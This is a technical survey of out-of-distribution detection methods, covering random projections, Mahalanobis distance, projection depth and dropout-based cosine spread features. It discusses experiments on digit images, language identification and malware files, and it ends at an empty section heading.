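When a detector projects an embedding $z$ onto randomly drawn directions, the spread of the results alone measures only the norm of $z$. The detector can measure how unusual $z$ is by comparing the results with a reference, such as the projections of the training data, although an exact formula sometimes gives the same measure without randomness.

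### Raw projections and the norm

Let $r$ be a direction whose $d$ coordinates are independent standard normal numbers. The projection of $z$ is $r\cdot z = \sum_i r_i z_i$. A sum of independent normal variables is also normal. Each term has mean zero and variance $z_i^2$, so

$$r\cdot z \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0, \|z\|^2\big).$$

The embeddings (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have norm 5, so the projections of both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, and the two embeddings cannot be distinguished by the spread of their projections.

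The average of the squared projections onto $K$ random directions estimates the squared norm $\|z\|^2$. Each squared projection equals $\|z\|^2$ times the square of a standard normal variable, which has mean 1 and variance 2. The estimate is therefore unbiased, with a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/K}$. *Sparse Random Matrices for Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) states the same result as a scaled chi-squared distribution. The relative standard error is 14% for $K = 100$ and 1% for $K = 20{,}000$. Computing the norm directly takes about as much work as one projection and has no sampling error.

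Other statistics of the projected values, such as their range or entropy, have the same limitation. If $z$ and $z'$ have the same norm, some rotation $Q$ turns one into the other, so

$$r\cdot z' = r\cdot (Qz) = (Q^\top r)\cdot z .$$

Rotating a standard Gaussian vector does not change its distribution, so if $z$ and $z'$ have the same norm, $K$ projections of $z'$ have the same joint distribution as $K$ projections of $z$. Cosine distance carries even less information. If a detector multiplies $z$ by two independent Gaussian matrices, each result is $\|z\|$ times a vector of standard normal numbers. The norm cancels out of the cosine distance between the two results, so this distance has the same distribution for every nonzero embedding.

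The argument requires isotropic directions, meaning that no direction is more likely than another. Directions whose coordinates are randomly $+1$ or $-1$ are not isotropic. They project (5, 0) to 5 or −5, but (3, 4) to 7, 1, −1 or −7. The variance is 25 in both cases, but the range differs. This difference depends on how the embedding lines up with the coordinate axes, which may have nothing to do with the training data.

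A detector usually draws its directions once and reuses them for every input. Then (3, 4) and (5, 0) will generally give different spreads, but which is larger depends on the draw. Reused directions become informative when the detector compares each value with those of familiar inputs in the same direction.

### Class averages and final-layer weights as references

One possible reference is the average embedding $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ in the training data. The difference between the projections of $z$ and $\mu_c$ is $r\cdot(z-\mu_c)$, which has variance $\|z-\mu_c\|^2$, so its spread measures the distance from $z$ to the class average. If a class average is (5, 0), the embedding (5, 0) is at distance 0 and (3, 4) is at distance about 4.5, so the detector can now separate them. *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* (Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina,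 2020) checks whether the nearest class average stays the same across random projections. Hyperdimensional feature fusion compares projected embeddings with a stored vector for each class.

The final layer's weights can also serve as a reference. The logit of a class is $w\cdot z$, apart from the bias, where $w$ is that class's weight vector. The WeiPer detector adds noise to these vectors. If the noise $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate, then

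$$(w+\varepsilon)\cdot z \sim \mathcal{N}\big(w\cdot z,\ \sigma^2\|z\|^2\big).$$

The average recovers the logit, and the spread again recovers only the norm. With $w = (1, 0)$, the logits are 5 for (5, 0) and 3 for (3, 4), so the weights separate the two embeddings. Identifying which one is unusual still requires a comparison with the values that familiar inputs produce.

### Projection outlyingness and Mahalanobis distance

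The most direct reference is the training data in each projection. Random projection outlyingness compares the projected embedding with the middle of the projected training set $X$:

$$O(z) = \max_{u}\ \frac{|u\cdot z-\mathrm{med}(u\cdot X)|}{\mathrm{MAD}(u\cdot X)},$$

where the directions $u$ have length 1. The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the projected training values from their own median. Projection depth, $1/(1+O(z))$, turns this into a measure of how central a point is. It is 1 at the centre and approaches 0 far away.

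Statisticians prefer the median and MAD because a few extreme values barely affect them. Suppose the training values in one direction are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The median is 3 and the MAD is 1, so a new value of 6 has an outlyingness of 3. Using the mean (4) and standard deviation (3.2) instead gives a score of only 0.6, because the value of 10 inflates the standard deviation.

If the mean and standard deviation replace the median and MAD, however, the maximum has an exact formula. Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance matrix of the training embeddings. In direction $u$, the projected mean is $u\cdot\mu$ and the projected variance is $u^\top\Sigma u$. Write $a=\Sigma^{-1/2}(z-\mu)$ and $v=\Sigma^{1/2}u$. The score in direction $u$ is then

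$$\frac{|u\cdot(z-\mu)|}{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u}} = \frac{|v\cdot a|}{\|v\|} \le \|a\|,$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The two sides are equal when $v$ points along $a$, which happens when $u$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$. The maximum over all directions is therefore

$$\|a\| = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)},$$

which is the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far a point lies from a dataset given the data's own variation in each direction. Pokotylo, Mozharovskyi and Dyckerhoff (2016), in *Depth and depth-based classification with R-package ddalpha*, credit this result to earlier work by Dyckerhoff.

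For example, suppose the training embeddings have mean (0, 0) and uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 5 and 1. The Mahalanobis distance of (5, 0) from the mean is 1, and that of (3, 4) is $\sqrt{(3/5)^2+4^2} \approx 4.0$. Both points have norm 5, but only (3, 4) would be unusual in this dataset.

When the training embeddings are Gaussian, outlyingness based on the median and MAD ranks inputs in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance. The median equals the mean in every direction and the MAD is 0.67 standard deviations, so the maximum outlyingness over all directions is 1.48 times the Mahalanobis distance. Random directions are more clearly useful when the data are not Gaussian or contain outliers. Pokotylo and colleagues note that finding the exact maximum with the median and MAD quickly becomes intractable as the dataset and its dimension grow.

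### How many directions the maximum needs

A random search finds the best direction only approximately, and the approximation gets worse as the dimension rises. Nagy, Dyckerhoff and Mozharovskyi (2019) studied this problem in *Uniform convergence rates for the approximated halfspace and projection depth*. Some of their clearest numerical results are for halfspace depth, a related measure equal to the smallest share of the data on one side of any flat boundary through a point. For Gaussian data this depth ranges from 0 to 0.5. The table shows approximate bounds on the worst error of the random search.

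| Random directions | 5 dimensions | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

In 20 dimensions, even 100,000 directions can leave an error equal to a fifth of the scale. Nagy and colleagues conclude that, above five dimensions, a reasonable number of random directions does not give enough precision for practical use. Neural network embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions. These errors are worst cases over all points, though, and a detector only needs to rank inputs correctly.

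The ranking can also fail when an input is unusual only in a direction where the training data vary little. Suppose that 128-dimensional training embeddings are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 in 127 coordinates and 0.01 in the last. A new embedding equals the training mean except that its last coordinate differs by 1. Its Mahalanobis distance is 100, compared with about 11 for a typical training embedding. But random directions give little weight to any single coordinate, so its largest deviation over 1,000 of them is only about 0.3 standard deviations, while that of a typical training embedding is about 3.4. The random search would therefore rank the unusual embedding as more familiar than almost all the training data.

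The obvious remedy is to use more directions. *A Trainable Centrality Framework for Modern Data* (2025) increases the number with the dimension, but caps it at 50,000 to limit computation. Another approach is to choose directions using the data. *A Stability Framework for Parameter Selection in the Minimum Covariance Determinant Problem* (2024) describes a method that draws lines through random pairs of observations, which works better in high dimensions or when the outliers lie in particular directions. It suits finding outliers already in a dataset, since some of the lines will point towards them. An OOD detector normally has only familiar training data to draw lines through. In the example above, nearly all such lines would run along the 127 wide coordinates and miss the narrow one.

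### Deep Random Projection Outlyingness

Bauw, Velasco-Forero and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Random Projection Outlyingness for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, changed the measure in two ways. They trained a network to produce embeddings in which normal examples have low outlyingness, and they replaced the maximum over directions with the mean. If $\Phi(x)$ is the embedding of input $x$, training minimises

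$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{u}\ \frac{|u\cdot\Phi(x_i)-\mathrm{med}(u\cdot\Phi(X))|}{\mathrm{MAD}(u\cdot\Phi(X))}$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The random directions stay fixed while the network learns.

Bauw and colleagues' main baseline was Deep SVDD, which trains a network to place normal examples close to a single centre and scores new examples by their Euclidean distance from it. For each test, they randomly chose one to four classes of an image dataset as normal and treated the rest as anomalies. They used 1,000 directions and averaged the AUROC over 30 runs. The shallow version in the table applies the original outlyingness measure directly to the pixels, with medians and MADs from the training set.

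| Dataset | Normal classes | Shallow, maximum | Deep SVDD | Deep, maximum | Deep, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.846 | 0.886 | 0.880 | 0.901 |
| MNIST | 4 | 0.665 | 0.789 | 0.774 | 0.787 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.911 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 0.676 | 0.773 | 0.775 | 0.778 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.576 | 0.642 | 0.602 | 0.631 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.519 | 0.536 | 0.537 | 0.539 |

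The deep version did better with the mean than with the maximum in all 12 combinations of dataset and number of classes. On raw pixels, the maximum did better in 8 of the 12. Bauw and colleagues explain that the maximum makes a poor training objective because it uses only the worst direction for each example, whereas the mean uses all of them.

The mean version scored higher than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 12 combinations, but never by more than 0.015, while the standard deviation between runs was 0.04 to 0.09. Much of that variation comes from choosing different normal classes in each run, so it does not by itself rule out a consistent small gain. The gain was larger on a set of satellite measurements, where the AUROC was 0.730 against 0.682 for Deep SVDD. Both methods had some help from labelled anomalies, because Bauw and colleagues kept the training epoch with the best validation AUROC, which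 requires labelled anomalies to compute.

The similarity to Deep SVDD may have a mathematical explanation. If the training embeddings vary equally in all directions, every direction has the same MAD, and the mean score is proportional to the Euclidean distance from the centre, which Deep SVDD also uses. The two methods can differ only to the extent that the training embeddings vary more in some directions than in others.

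Bauw and colleagues also argue that the network helps when the normal data consist of several groups. Pokotylo and colleagues note that projection depth and similar measures describe the dataset as a whole and cannot represent separate clusters. For example, if the training data form two equal clusters around (−10, 0) and (10, 0), the most central point is (0, 0), in the empty space between them. A trained network can bring the clusters together. On MNIST, its advantage over the shallow version that uses the maximum grew from 0.05 with one normal class to 0.12 with four. On CIFAR-10, it shrank from 0.06 to 0.02, as all the methods came close to chance.

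### Averaging over directions

A mean over random directions is much easier to estimate than a maximum. In the equal-variation case, 1,000 directions are enough to estimate the mean deviation to within about 2%, almost regardless of the dimension. This fits another of Bauw and colleagues' results, that changing the number of directions from 100 to 2,000 made almost no difference on Fashion-MNIST. But the mean measures something different from the maximum, and it would also miss the unusual embedding in the earlier example with one narrow coordinate. More directions would not help, because nearly all of them give that coordinate little weight.

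Integrated rank-weighted depth is an averaged measure that uses ranks instead of distances. Let $F_u(t)$ be the share of the training embeddings whose projection onto $u$ is at most $t$. The depth of $z$ is

$$D(z) = \mathbb{E}_u\Big[\min\big\{F_u(u\cdot z),\ 1-F_u(u\cdot z)\big\}\Big].$$

If 30 of 1,000 training values lie below $u\cdot z$, that direction contributes 0.03. A point in the middle of the data has a depth near 0.5, and unusual points have lower depths. The measure needs no covariance matrix and does not assume that the data are Gaussian. However, once a point lies beyond all the training values in some direction, that direction contributes zero no matter how much further out the point moves.

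*Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (Colombo, Gomes and colleagues, 2022) uses this depth in a detector called TRUSTED. The detector averages each text's embeddings from all layers of a language model, then calculates the depth of that average among the training texts of the predicted class. Using a separate reference set for each class reduces the problem of empty space between clusters.

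TRUSTED was tested on three language models, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, trained to classify news topics, questions or the sentiment of reviews. The main comparison covers 1,440 combinations of model, training data, OOD data, random seed and training checkpoint. TRUSTED had an average AUROC of 0.970, compared with 0.938 for Mahalanobis distance on the last layer and 0.897 for maximum softmax probability. With OOD as the positive class, its FPR95 was 15.4%, compared with 19.8% for Mahalanobis distance.

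Much of the advantage depended on which layers the detector used.

| AUROC | Last layer | All layers joined end to end | Average of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.938 | 0.904 | 0.812 |
| Integrated rank-weighted depth | 0.926 | 0.961 | 0.970 |

On the last layer alone, the random-direction method had a slightly worse AUROC than Mahalanobis distance and a much worse FPR95, at 37.8%. It outperformed Mahalanobis distance when it combined the last layer with the logits, with an AUROC of 0.955 or 0.959 depending on how they were combined, and did best when it averaged all the layers. Colombo and colleagues suggest that combined layers are too far from Gaussian for Mahalanobis distance. Their results support combining ranks with averaged layers, but do not show that random directions are better in general.

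The overall result had exceptions. When the training data were questions from the TREC dataset, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.990 and TRUSTED had 0.976. Mahalanobis distance also overtook TRUSTED on RoBERTa after more than 10,000 training steps. A follow-up, *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023), compared both scores and a cosine score at each layer of a model trained on film reviews. The best layer varied with the OOD dataset and was rarely the last.

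### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Researchers often justify random projections with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 result about compressing sets of points. Bauw and colleagues call it the fundamental argument for using random projections on high-dimensional data. One version, from *On Sparsity and Sub-Gaussianity in the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma* (2024), takes $n$ points in any number of dimensions and an allowed error $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. If

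$$k \ge \frac{8\ln n}{\epsilon^2-\epsilon^3},$$

then some matrix $A$ maps the points into $k$ dimensions and changes the squared distance between any two distinct points by a proportion of at most $\epsilon$:

$$\left|\frac{\|A(x_i-x_j)\|^2}{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}-1\right| \le \epsilon .$$

The proof applies the norm result to differences between points. Since $Ax_i-Ax_j=A(x_i-x_j)$, the projected distance is the norm of one projected vector. If the entries of $A$ are Gaussian with variance $1/k$, the squared projected distance equals the original squared distance on average, with a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/k}$. The chance of an error larger than $\epsilon$ falls exponentially as $k$ grows, so for large enough $k$ the sum of these chances over all pairs is below 1. Some matrix must therefore keep the error within $\epsilon$ for every pair.

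The required $k$ does not depend on the original dimension, but it can be large. For 10,000 embeddings, keeping the error within 50% requires 590 dimensions, and keeping it within 10% requires 8,187. If the original embeddings have 512 dimensions, neither guarantee allows any compression. The bound is conservative because it covers all 50 million pairs. A single pair projected into 590 dimensions typically has an error of about 6%, and Drenkow and colleagues note that projections usually preserve distances with far fewer dimensions than the theory requires.

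The lemma applies equally to all points, so it does not imply that ID and OOD embeddings are separable. If feature collapse has mapped an unfamiliar input onto the same embedding as a familiar one, their distance is zero before and after projection. If the two groups overlap in the original space, preserving distances will preserve the overlap. The lemma also concerns Euclidean distance, which may not be a useful measure here. In the example with a narrow coordinate, the unusual embedding was only 1 unit from the training mean, while typical training embeddings were about 11 units away. The unusual embedding would still look familiar after a projection that preserved these distances perfectly.

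Even a 10% error can reverse the order of an embedding's two nearest neighbours if their squared distances are 1.00 and 1.05. The lemma therefore mainly supports using random projection to save computation when a detector based on Euclidean distance already works.

### Random projections and simple detectors

Random projections add no information about the input, since a detector that has the embedding $z$ can generate them itself. But they can help a simple detector use information it would otherwise miss. Suppose a detector checks each coordinate of an embedding separately and flags any value more than 4 standard deviations from the mean. The training data have two coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a correlation of 0.9. The embedding (2, −2) is only 2 standard deviations from the mean in each coordinate, so the detector accepts it.

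The combination is very unusual, however, because the two coordinates normally rise and fall together. Along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (2, −2), the training data have a standard deviation of only 0.32, so the embedding lies 8.9 standard deviations from the mean. It deviates by more than 4 standard deviations along about 27% of all directions, so ten random directions have a 96% chance of including at least one that makes the detector flag it. Mahalanobis distance gives the 8.9 without any random directions, but requires the detector to estimate and invert the covariance matrix.

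## Controlled experiments that add spread to final-layer features

To test whether cosine spread improves detection, Nguyen and colleagues trained each detector twice, once with only the three final-layer features (maximum softmax probability, predictive entropy and mutual information) and once with the spread at every layer as well. Adding the spread raised the AUROC in 94 of their 96 main comparisons on images, text and malware. The gains varied a lot, and some of the largest came from a detector that had done poorly with the final-layer features alone.

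### From dropout passes to a detector

The method needs a network that its designers trained with dropout. The steps for each input are:

1. Run the input through the network 32 times with dropout on, dropping each unit with probability 0.1, and keep the embedding from every layer.
2. At each layer, flatten the embeddings into vectors, compute the cosine distance between every two of them, and keep the largest.
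3. Compute the three final-layer features from the 32 softmax outputs.
4. Join all these numbers into one list and pass it to a trained detector.

If $h_{i,t}$ is the embedding from layer $i$ in pass $t$, the spread feature for that layer is

$$s_i = \max_{t<t'}\left(1-\frac{h_{i,t}\cdot h_{i,t'}}{\|h_{i,t}\|\,\|h_{i,t'}\|}\right).$$

For example, suppose three passes give the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The pairwise cosine distances are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.04, so the feature is the largest, 0.4. A network with $N$ layers produces $N$ spread features, and the detector receives these plus three other numbers, $N+3$ in total.

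The detector is a second, much smaller model that learns from labelled ID and OOD examples how to combine the features. Nguyen and colleagues tried two kinds. Logistic regression computes

$$P(\text{OOD}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_k w_k f_k)}},$$

where $f_k$ are the features and the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b$ come from training. A penalty discourages large weights, and its strength comes from three-fold cross-validation, in which each third of the training examples serves once as a test set. The other detector was a random forest of 500 decision trees, each of which applies a series of thresholds to the features. Logistic regression can only use a feature in one direction, so that more spread always raises the probability or always lowers it. A forest can also treat a middling value as the unusual one, or use a feature only when another is high.

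For logistic regression, they rescaled each feature so that its smallest value in the training examples became 0 and its largest became 1. This makes the scale sensitive to extreme values. If nineteen training values lie between 0 and 100 and the twentieth is 1,000, the nineteen end up in the bottom tenth of the scale. Trees depend only on the order of the values, so rescaling does not affect them.

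Labelled OOD examples are often scarce, especially in computer security, so Nguyen and colleagues varied the training set from 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD inputs down to 10 of each. They repeated each experiment 100 times with freshly drawn examples.

The 32 passes take about 32 times as much computation as one, but a system that already computes mutual information from dropout has to run them anyway. For such a system, the method adds only 496 cosine distances per layer and a small detector. Unlike a nearest-neighbour detector, it doesn't need to store the training data. Nguyen and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal but give no run times. They used a machine with 80 processor cores and one 16 GB Tesla P100 graphics card.

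They also kept the dropout rate and the number of passes fixed, though other work on text suggests that both can matter. *Distribution Calibration for Out-of-Domain Detection with Bayesian Approximation* (2022) averaged softmax outputs over dropout passes and measured detection by F1, which combines the share of OOD inputs found with the share of flags that were correct. F1 rose from 50.1 with one pass to 66.8 with 10, 70.1 with 100 and 70.8 with 1,000. But 10 passes at a dropout rate of 0.7 worked better than 1,000 at 0.3. These results are for averaged predictions, so the best settings for cosine spread could be different.

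### Digits

For the image experiments, Nguyen and colleagues trained LeNet5 on MNIST digits for 100 epochs. The OOD inputs came from three datasets, which were notMNIST (letters), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and Kuzushiji-MNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). They trained the detector to tell digits apart from images in one of these datasets and tested it on the other two, so it could not succeed merely by learning what one kind of unfamiliar image looks like.

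Adding spread raised the AUROC in all 36 comparisons, which covered six pairs of training and test datasets, three training sizes and two detectors. The increases ranged from 0.003 to 0.032. With clothing for training, Japanese characters for testing and 1,000 examples per class, the AUROC of logistic regression rose from 0.969 to 0.979. The chance that it ranks a random digit as more unusual than a random Japanese character thus fell from 3.1% to 2.1%.

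The table averages the AUROC over the six pairs of datasets.

| Examples per class | Logistic regression, final layer only | Logistic regression, with spread | Forest, final layer only | Forest, with spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.967 | 0.980 | 0.960 | 0.983 |
| 100 | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| 10 | 0.960 | 0.970 | 0.942 | 0.967 |

The forest gained about twice as much from spread as logistic regression did, but it scored lower with only the three final-layer features. A fairer estimate of what spread adds therefore compares the best detector without it to the best detector with it. That gain is 0.016 at 1,000 examples per class and 0.010 at 10.

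Accuracy, which depends on the threshold as well as the ranking, rose in 32 of the 36 comparisons. It fell in two, both of which used logistic regression with letters for training and Japanese characters for testing. With 1,000 examples per class, accuracy fell from 0.900 to 0.893 even though the AUROC rose.

Nguyen and colleagues state that the standard deviations between runs were much smaller than the gains. This is true for most of the larger training sets but not for all the small ones. With clothing for training, Japanese characters for testing and 10 examples per class, adding spread improved logistic regression by 0.004, while the standard deviations were 0.024 without spread and 0.035 with it. An average over 100 independent runs is about ten times as precise as a single run, but a difference of 0.004 could still easily be chance. The runs also differed only in the detector's examples,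 so the standard deviations do not show how much retraining the digit network would change the gain.

To see which features the forests relied on, Nguyen and colleagues computed Gini importances, which measure how much the splits on each feature help to separate the two classes. The spread at the third layer was about as important as predictive entropy. This shows that the forests used the new feature, but not how much performance they would lose without it, because they could use related features instead.

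### Languages

The text experiments used a network that reads text one character at a time and identifies its language. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on French, Spanish, German, English, Italian and Portuguese passages from the WiLI dataset, with dropout before every layer. The OOD languages were Basque, Finnish, Luganda, Polish, Tongan and Xhosa. All twelve languages use the Latin alphabet, and the researchers removed accents and then limited the vocabulary to the 100 most common characters, so the network had to rely mostly on spelling patterns. Each passage was 200 characters long.

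They trained each detector on one OOD language and tested it on the other five. The AUROC rose in all 48 comparisons, by 0.06 on average. These are the results with 100 examples per class:

| OOD language in training | Logistic regression, final layer only | Logistic regression, with spread | Forest, final layer only | Forest, with spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.888 | 0.926 | 0.862 | 0.924 |
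| Finnish | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.864 | 0.913 |
| Luganda | 0.891 | 0.943 | 0.866 | 0.936 |
| Polish | 0.900 | 0.939 | 0.870 | 0.937 |
| Tongan | 0.857 | 0.886 | 0.765 | 0.915 |
| Xhosa | 0.894 | 0.944 | 0.864 | 0.939 |

The largest gain was 0.15, for the forest trained on Tongan. Much of it reflects how badly the forest did with only three features, since logistic regression reached 0.857 with the same three. The forest with spread scored 0.058 higher than that. Measured the same way, the average gain over the six languages in the table is about 0.04, which is still clearly larger than for the digits, where the final-layer features already left little room for improvement.

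The Tongan results also show how unreliable a detector can be when it learns from very few examples. With 10 examples per class and only the final-layer features, logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.791 with a standard deviation of 0.244. In some runs, the detector almost certainly learned the ordering backwards and scored below 0.5. With that average, scores all between 0.5 and 1 could have a standard deviation of at most about 0.247, and would come that close only if nearly all of them were almost exactly 0.5 or 1. Adding spread raised the average to 0.880 and roughly halved the standard deviation, to 0.125. The lower standard deviation may matter more to a user than the higher average, because a user trains the detector once, on whatever examples are available.

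Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether spread increases with unfamiliarity. Catalan is closely related to French and Italian, while Basque has no known relatives, so Basque should be less familiar to this network and score higher on a good measure of unfamiliarity. They put the spreads from all layers into one vector and took its norm. Basque texts tended to have larger norms than Catalan texts, though the two groups overlapped heavily. Mutual information had almost the same distribution for both languages. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only one pair of languages, and something other than their ancestry could explain the difference.

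### Malware

For malware detection, Nguyen and colleagues used MalConv, a convolutional network that reads the raw bytes of a program. They trained it for five epochs on EMBER2018, a collection of Windows programs that the scanning service VirusTotal had examined by 2018. They applied dropout only before the fully connected layers at the end, so the embeddings from the convolutional layers had no spread across passes.

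The experiments used two kinds of unfamiliar files. The first consisted of 363 files, out of 200,000 in the EMBER test set, whose most likely malware family did not appear in the training set. The second came from a Brazilian financial organisation and included only malware that VirusTotal had first seen before 2012.

| Unfamiliar files | Examples per class | Logistic regression, final layer only | Logistic regression, with spread | Forest, final layer only | Forest, with spread |
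|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen EMBER families | 100 | 0.789 | 0.793 | 0.757 | 0.791 |
| Unseen EMBER families | 50 | 0.786 | 0.783 | 0.752 | 0.782 |
| Unseen EMBER families | 25 | 0.778 | 0.766 | 0.748 | 0.770 |
| Brazilian malware | 100 | 0.685 | 0.741 | 0.724 | 0.839 |
| Brazilian malware | 50 | 0.680 | 0.734 | 0.705 | 0.813 |
| Brazilian malware | 25 | 0.668 | 0.712 | 0.679 | 0.776 |

Adding spread made a large difference on the Brazilian files, where the forest improved from 0.724 to 0.839 with 100 examples per class. The forest was also the better detector on these files without spread. On the unseen EMBER families, spread only raised the forest to the level that logistic regression had reached without it. With 25 examples per class, adding spread lowered logistic regression from 0.778 to 0.766, and the best result came from the three final-layer features alone.

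The EMBER test is closer to the problem of spotting a new malware family, because its familiar and unfamiliar files come from the same collection. The Brazilian files differ from the EMBER files in place of origin, age and purpose. Nguyen and colleagues reasonably give these differences as reasons to regard the Brazilian files as OOD, but a detector could score well by picking up a simple difference such as the age of the programs.

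They also reported recall, the share of OOD files that the detector flagged. For the forest with 100 examples per class, recall rose from 0.735 to 0.784 on the EMBER families and from 0.693 to 0.797 on the Brazilian files. But logistic regression's recall on the Brazilian files fell from 0.645 to 0.620, although its AUROC rose.

Recall is hard to interpret without the false positive rate. If a detector wrongly flagged 10% of the familiar EMBER files, it would raise about 20,000 false alarms while looking for 363 unfamiliar files. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021) report in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* that malware detection often needs a false positive rate of 0.01% or lower. A tool that only sends unusual files to an analyst could tolerate a higher rate, but an AUROC of 0.79 gives little indication of how well the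 tool would perform at any rate an analyst could handle.

### Euclidean spread and spectral normalisation

Two variations on the digit experiment show how much the result depends on the distance measure and the network. In one, Nguyen and colleagues replaced cosine distance with Euclidean distance. In the other, they kept cosine distance but trained the network with spectral normalisation. The table gives each detector's average change in AUROC from adding spread, over 18 comparisons.

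| Spread and network | Logistic regression | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, ordinary network | +0.011 | +0.024 |
| Euclidean, ordinary network | −0.009 | +0.004 |
| Cosine, spectrally normalised network | +0.001 | +0.012 |

Euclidean spread made logistic regression worse in 15 of 18 comparisons. With clothing for training, Japanese characters for testing and 10 examples per class, its AUROC fell from 0.968 to 0.942. The largest fall was from 0.961 to 0.923, with letters as the test set. But the forest improved slightly in 15 of 18 comparisons, so Euclidean spread seems to contain useful information that a linear detector cannot use reliably. The rescaling may be part of the reason, because an extreme distance in a small training set would compress all the others into a narrow range. Another possible reason is that the relationship between Euclidean spread and unfamiliarity changes between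 OOD datasets.

With the spectrally normalised network, adding spread barely changed the AUROC of logistic regression, with differences between −0.002 and +0.004 across all 18 comparisons. For example, it went from 0.988 to 0.987 with Japanese characters for training, clothing for testing and 1,000 examples per class. The forest still gained between 0.005 and 0.020, but again from a lower starting point. In a few cases, the accuracy of logistic regression improved somewhat more than its AUROC, for example from 0.937 to 0.946 with Japanese characters for training and letters for testing.

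Nguyen and colleagues conclude that spread can help without spectral normalisation, but that normalisation consistently improves detection. With 1,000 examples per class, logistic regression using only the three final-layer features averaged 0.985 on the normalised network, while the best average with spread on the ordinary network was 0.983. Their figures also suggest that, for these digits, changing how the network was trained helped at least as much as measuring spread and removed most of the benefit of spread. However, spectral normalisation requires retraining the network, which is not always possible once a system is in use.

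### Detection without unfamiliar examples

All the detectors so far learned from labelled OOD examples, but Nguyen and colleagues also tried two that learn only from familiar inputs. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) with a linear kernel finds a flat boundary with most of the training examples on one side, and treats inputs on the other side as unusual. An isolation forest splits the features at random and treats an input as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest.

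| OOD test set | SVM AUROC, without → with spread | Isolation forest AUROC, without → with spread | Isolation forest accuracy, without → with spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 0.556 → 0.191 | 0.876 → 0.858 | 0.804 → 0.618 |
| notMNIST | 0.533 → 0.307 | 0.842 → 0.869 | 0.766 → 0.632 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.526 → 0.212 | 0.861 → 0.883 | 0.791 → 0.650 |

An AUROC of 0.191 means that the SVM ranked a random Japanese character as more unusual than a random digit only 19% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance. Reversing the sign of its score would give an AUROC of 0.809, so the features did contain information about which images were unfamiliar. But a user with no OOD examples could not tell from the data that the score needed reversing.

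The mathematics of the SVM suggests why this happened. A linear one-class SVM scores an input as $w\cdot f$, where $f$ is the list of features and a higher score means more normal. Its weight vector is a sum of training examples,

$$w=\sum_n a_n f_n, \qquad a_n \ge 0.$$

Cosine distances, entropies and probabilities are never negative. Unless the features are centred first, the weights cannot be negative either, so a larger spread can only make an input look more normal. If unfamiliar images have larger spreads, adding spread features will shift the ranking in the wrong direction. A linear score with the opposite sign would have worked fairly well, so the SVM's failure can be explained without the non-linear relationship between the features and unfamiliarity that Nguyen and colleagues infer from these tests.

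With spread added, the isolation forest's AUROC fell by 0.018 on Japanese characters and rose by 0.027 on letters and 0.023 on clothing, but its accuracy fell by 13 to 19 percentage points on all three datasets. It still ranked inputs usably, but its threshold was in the wrong place. For comparison, the supervised forest with spread and 10 examples per class reached an AUROC of 0.969 and an accuracy of about 0.91 on Japanese characters. Nguyen and colleagues reasonably conclude that setting the threshold requires a few OOD examples.

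They did not report how well spread works as a score by itself. Since they expected more spread for unfamiliar inputs, a detector could simply add up the spreads and flag high totals. Raina (2025), in *Logit Disagreement*, tested a related score on the same three OOD datasets and a fourth, Omniglot, which contains handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. He used a LeNet5 whose weights follow learned normal distributions, in place of dropout, and drew 500 networks from them. If $z_m$ is the logit of the predicted class in network $m$, with negative values replaced by a tiny positive number, the score is

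$$D=\frac{1}{\sum_m \eta_m^2}, \qquad \eta_m=\frac{z_m}{\sum_k z_k}.$$

$D$ equals $500/(1+c^2)$, where $c$ is the standard deviation of the logits divided by their mean. If all 500 networks give the same logit, $D$ is 500. If the standard deviation is half the mean, $D$ is 400. A low value means the networks disagree. Like cosine distance, the score does not change when every logit is multiplied by the same positive number.

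Raina found that the spread score reached AUROCs between 0.959 and 0.994 on the four datasets without using any OOD examples. It beat mutual information on all four but did worse than predictive entropy on three. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the new score and predictive entropy had similar AUROCs, but the new score missed fewer unfamiliar images at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. With Places365 scenes as OOD inputs, it missed 26% of the scenes, compared with 37% for predictive entropy. These results support using output-layer spread as a score that needs no trained detector, but the experiments did not cover the spread of hidden layers.

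### Missing baselines and controls

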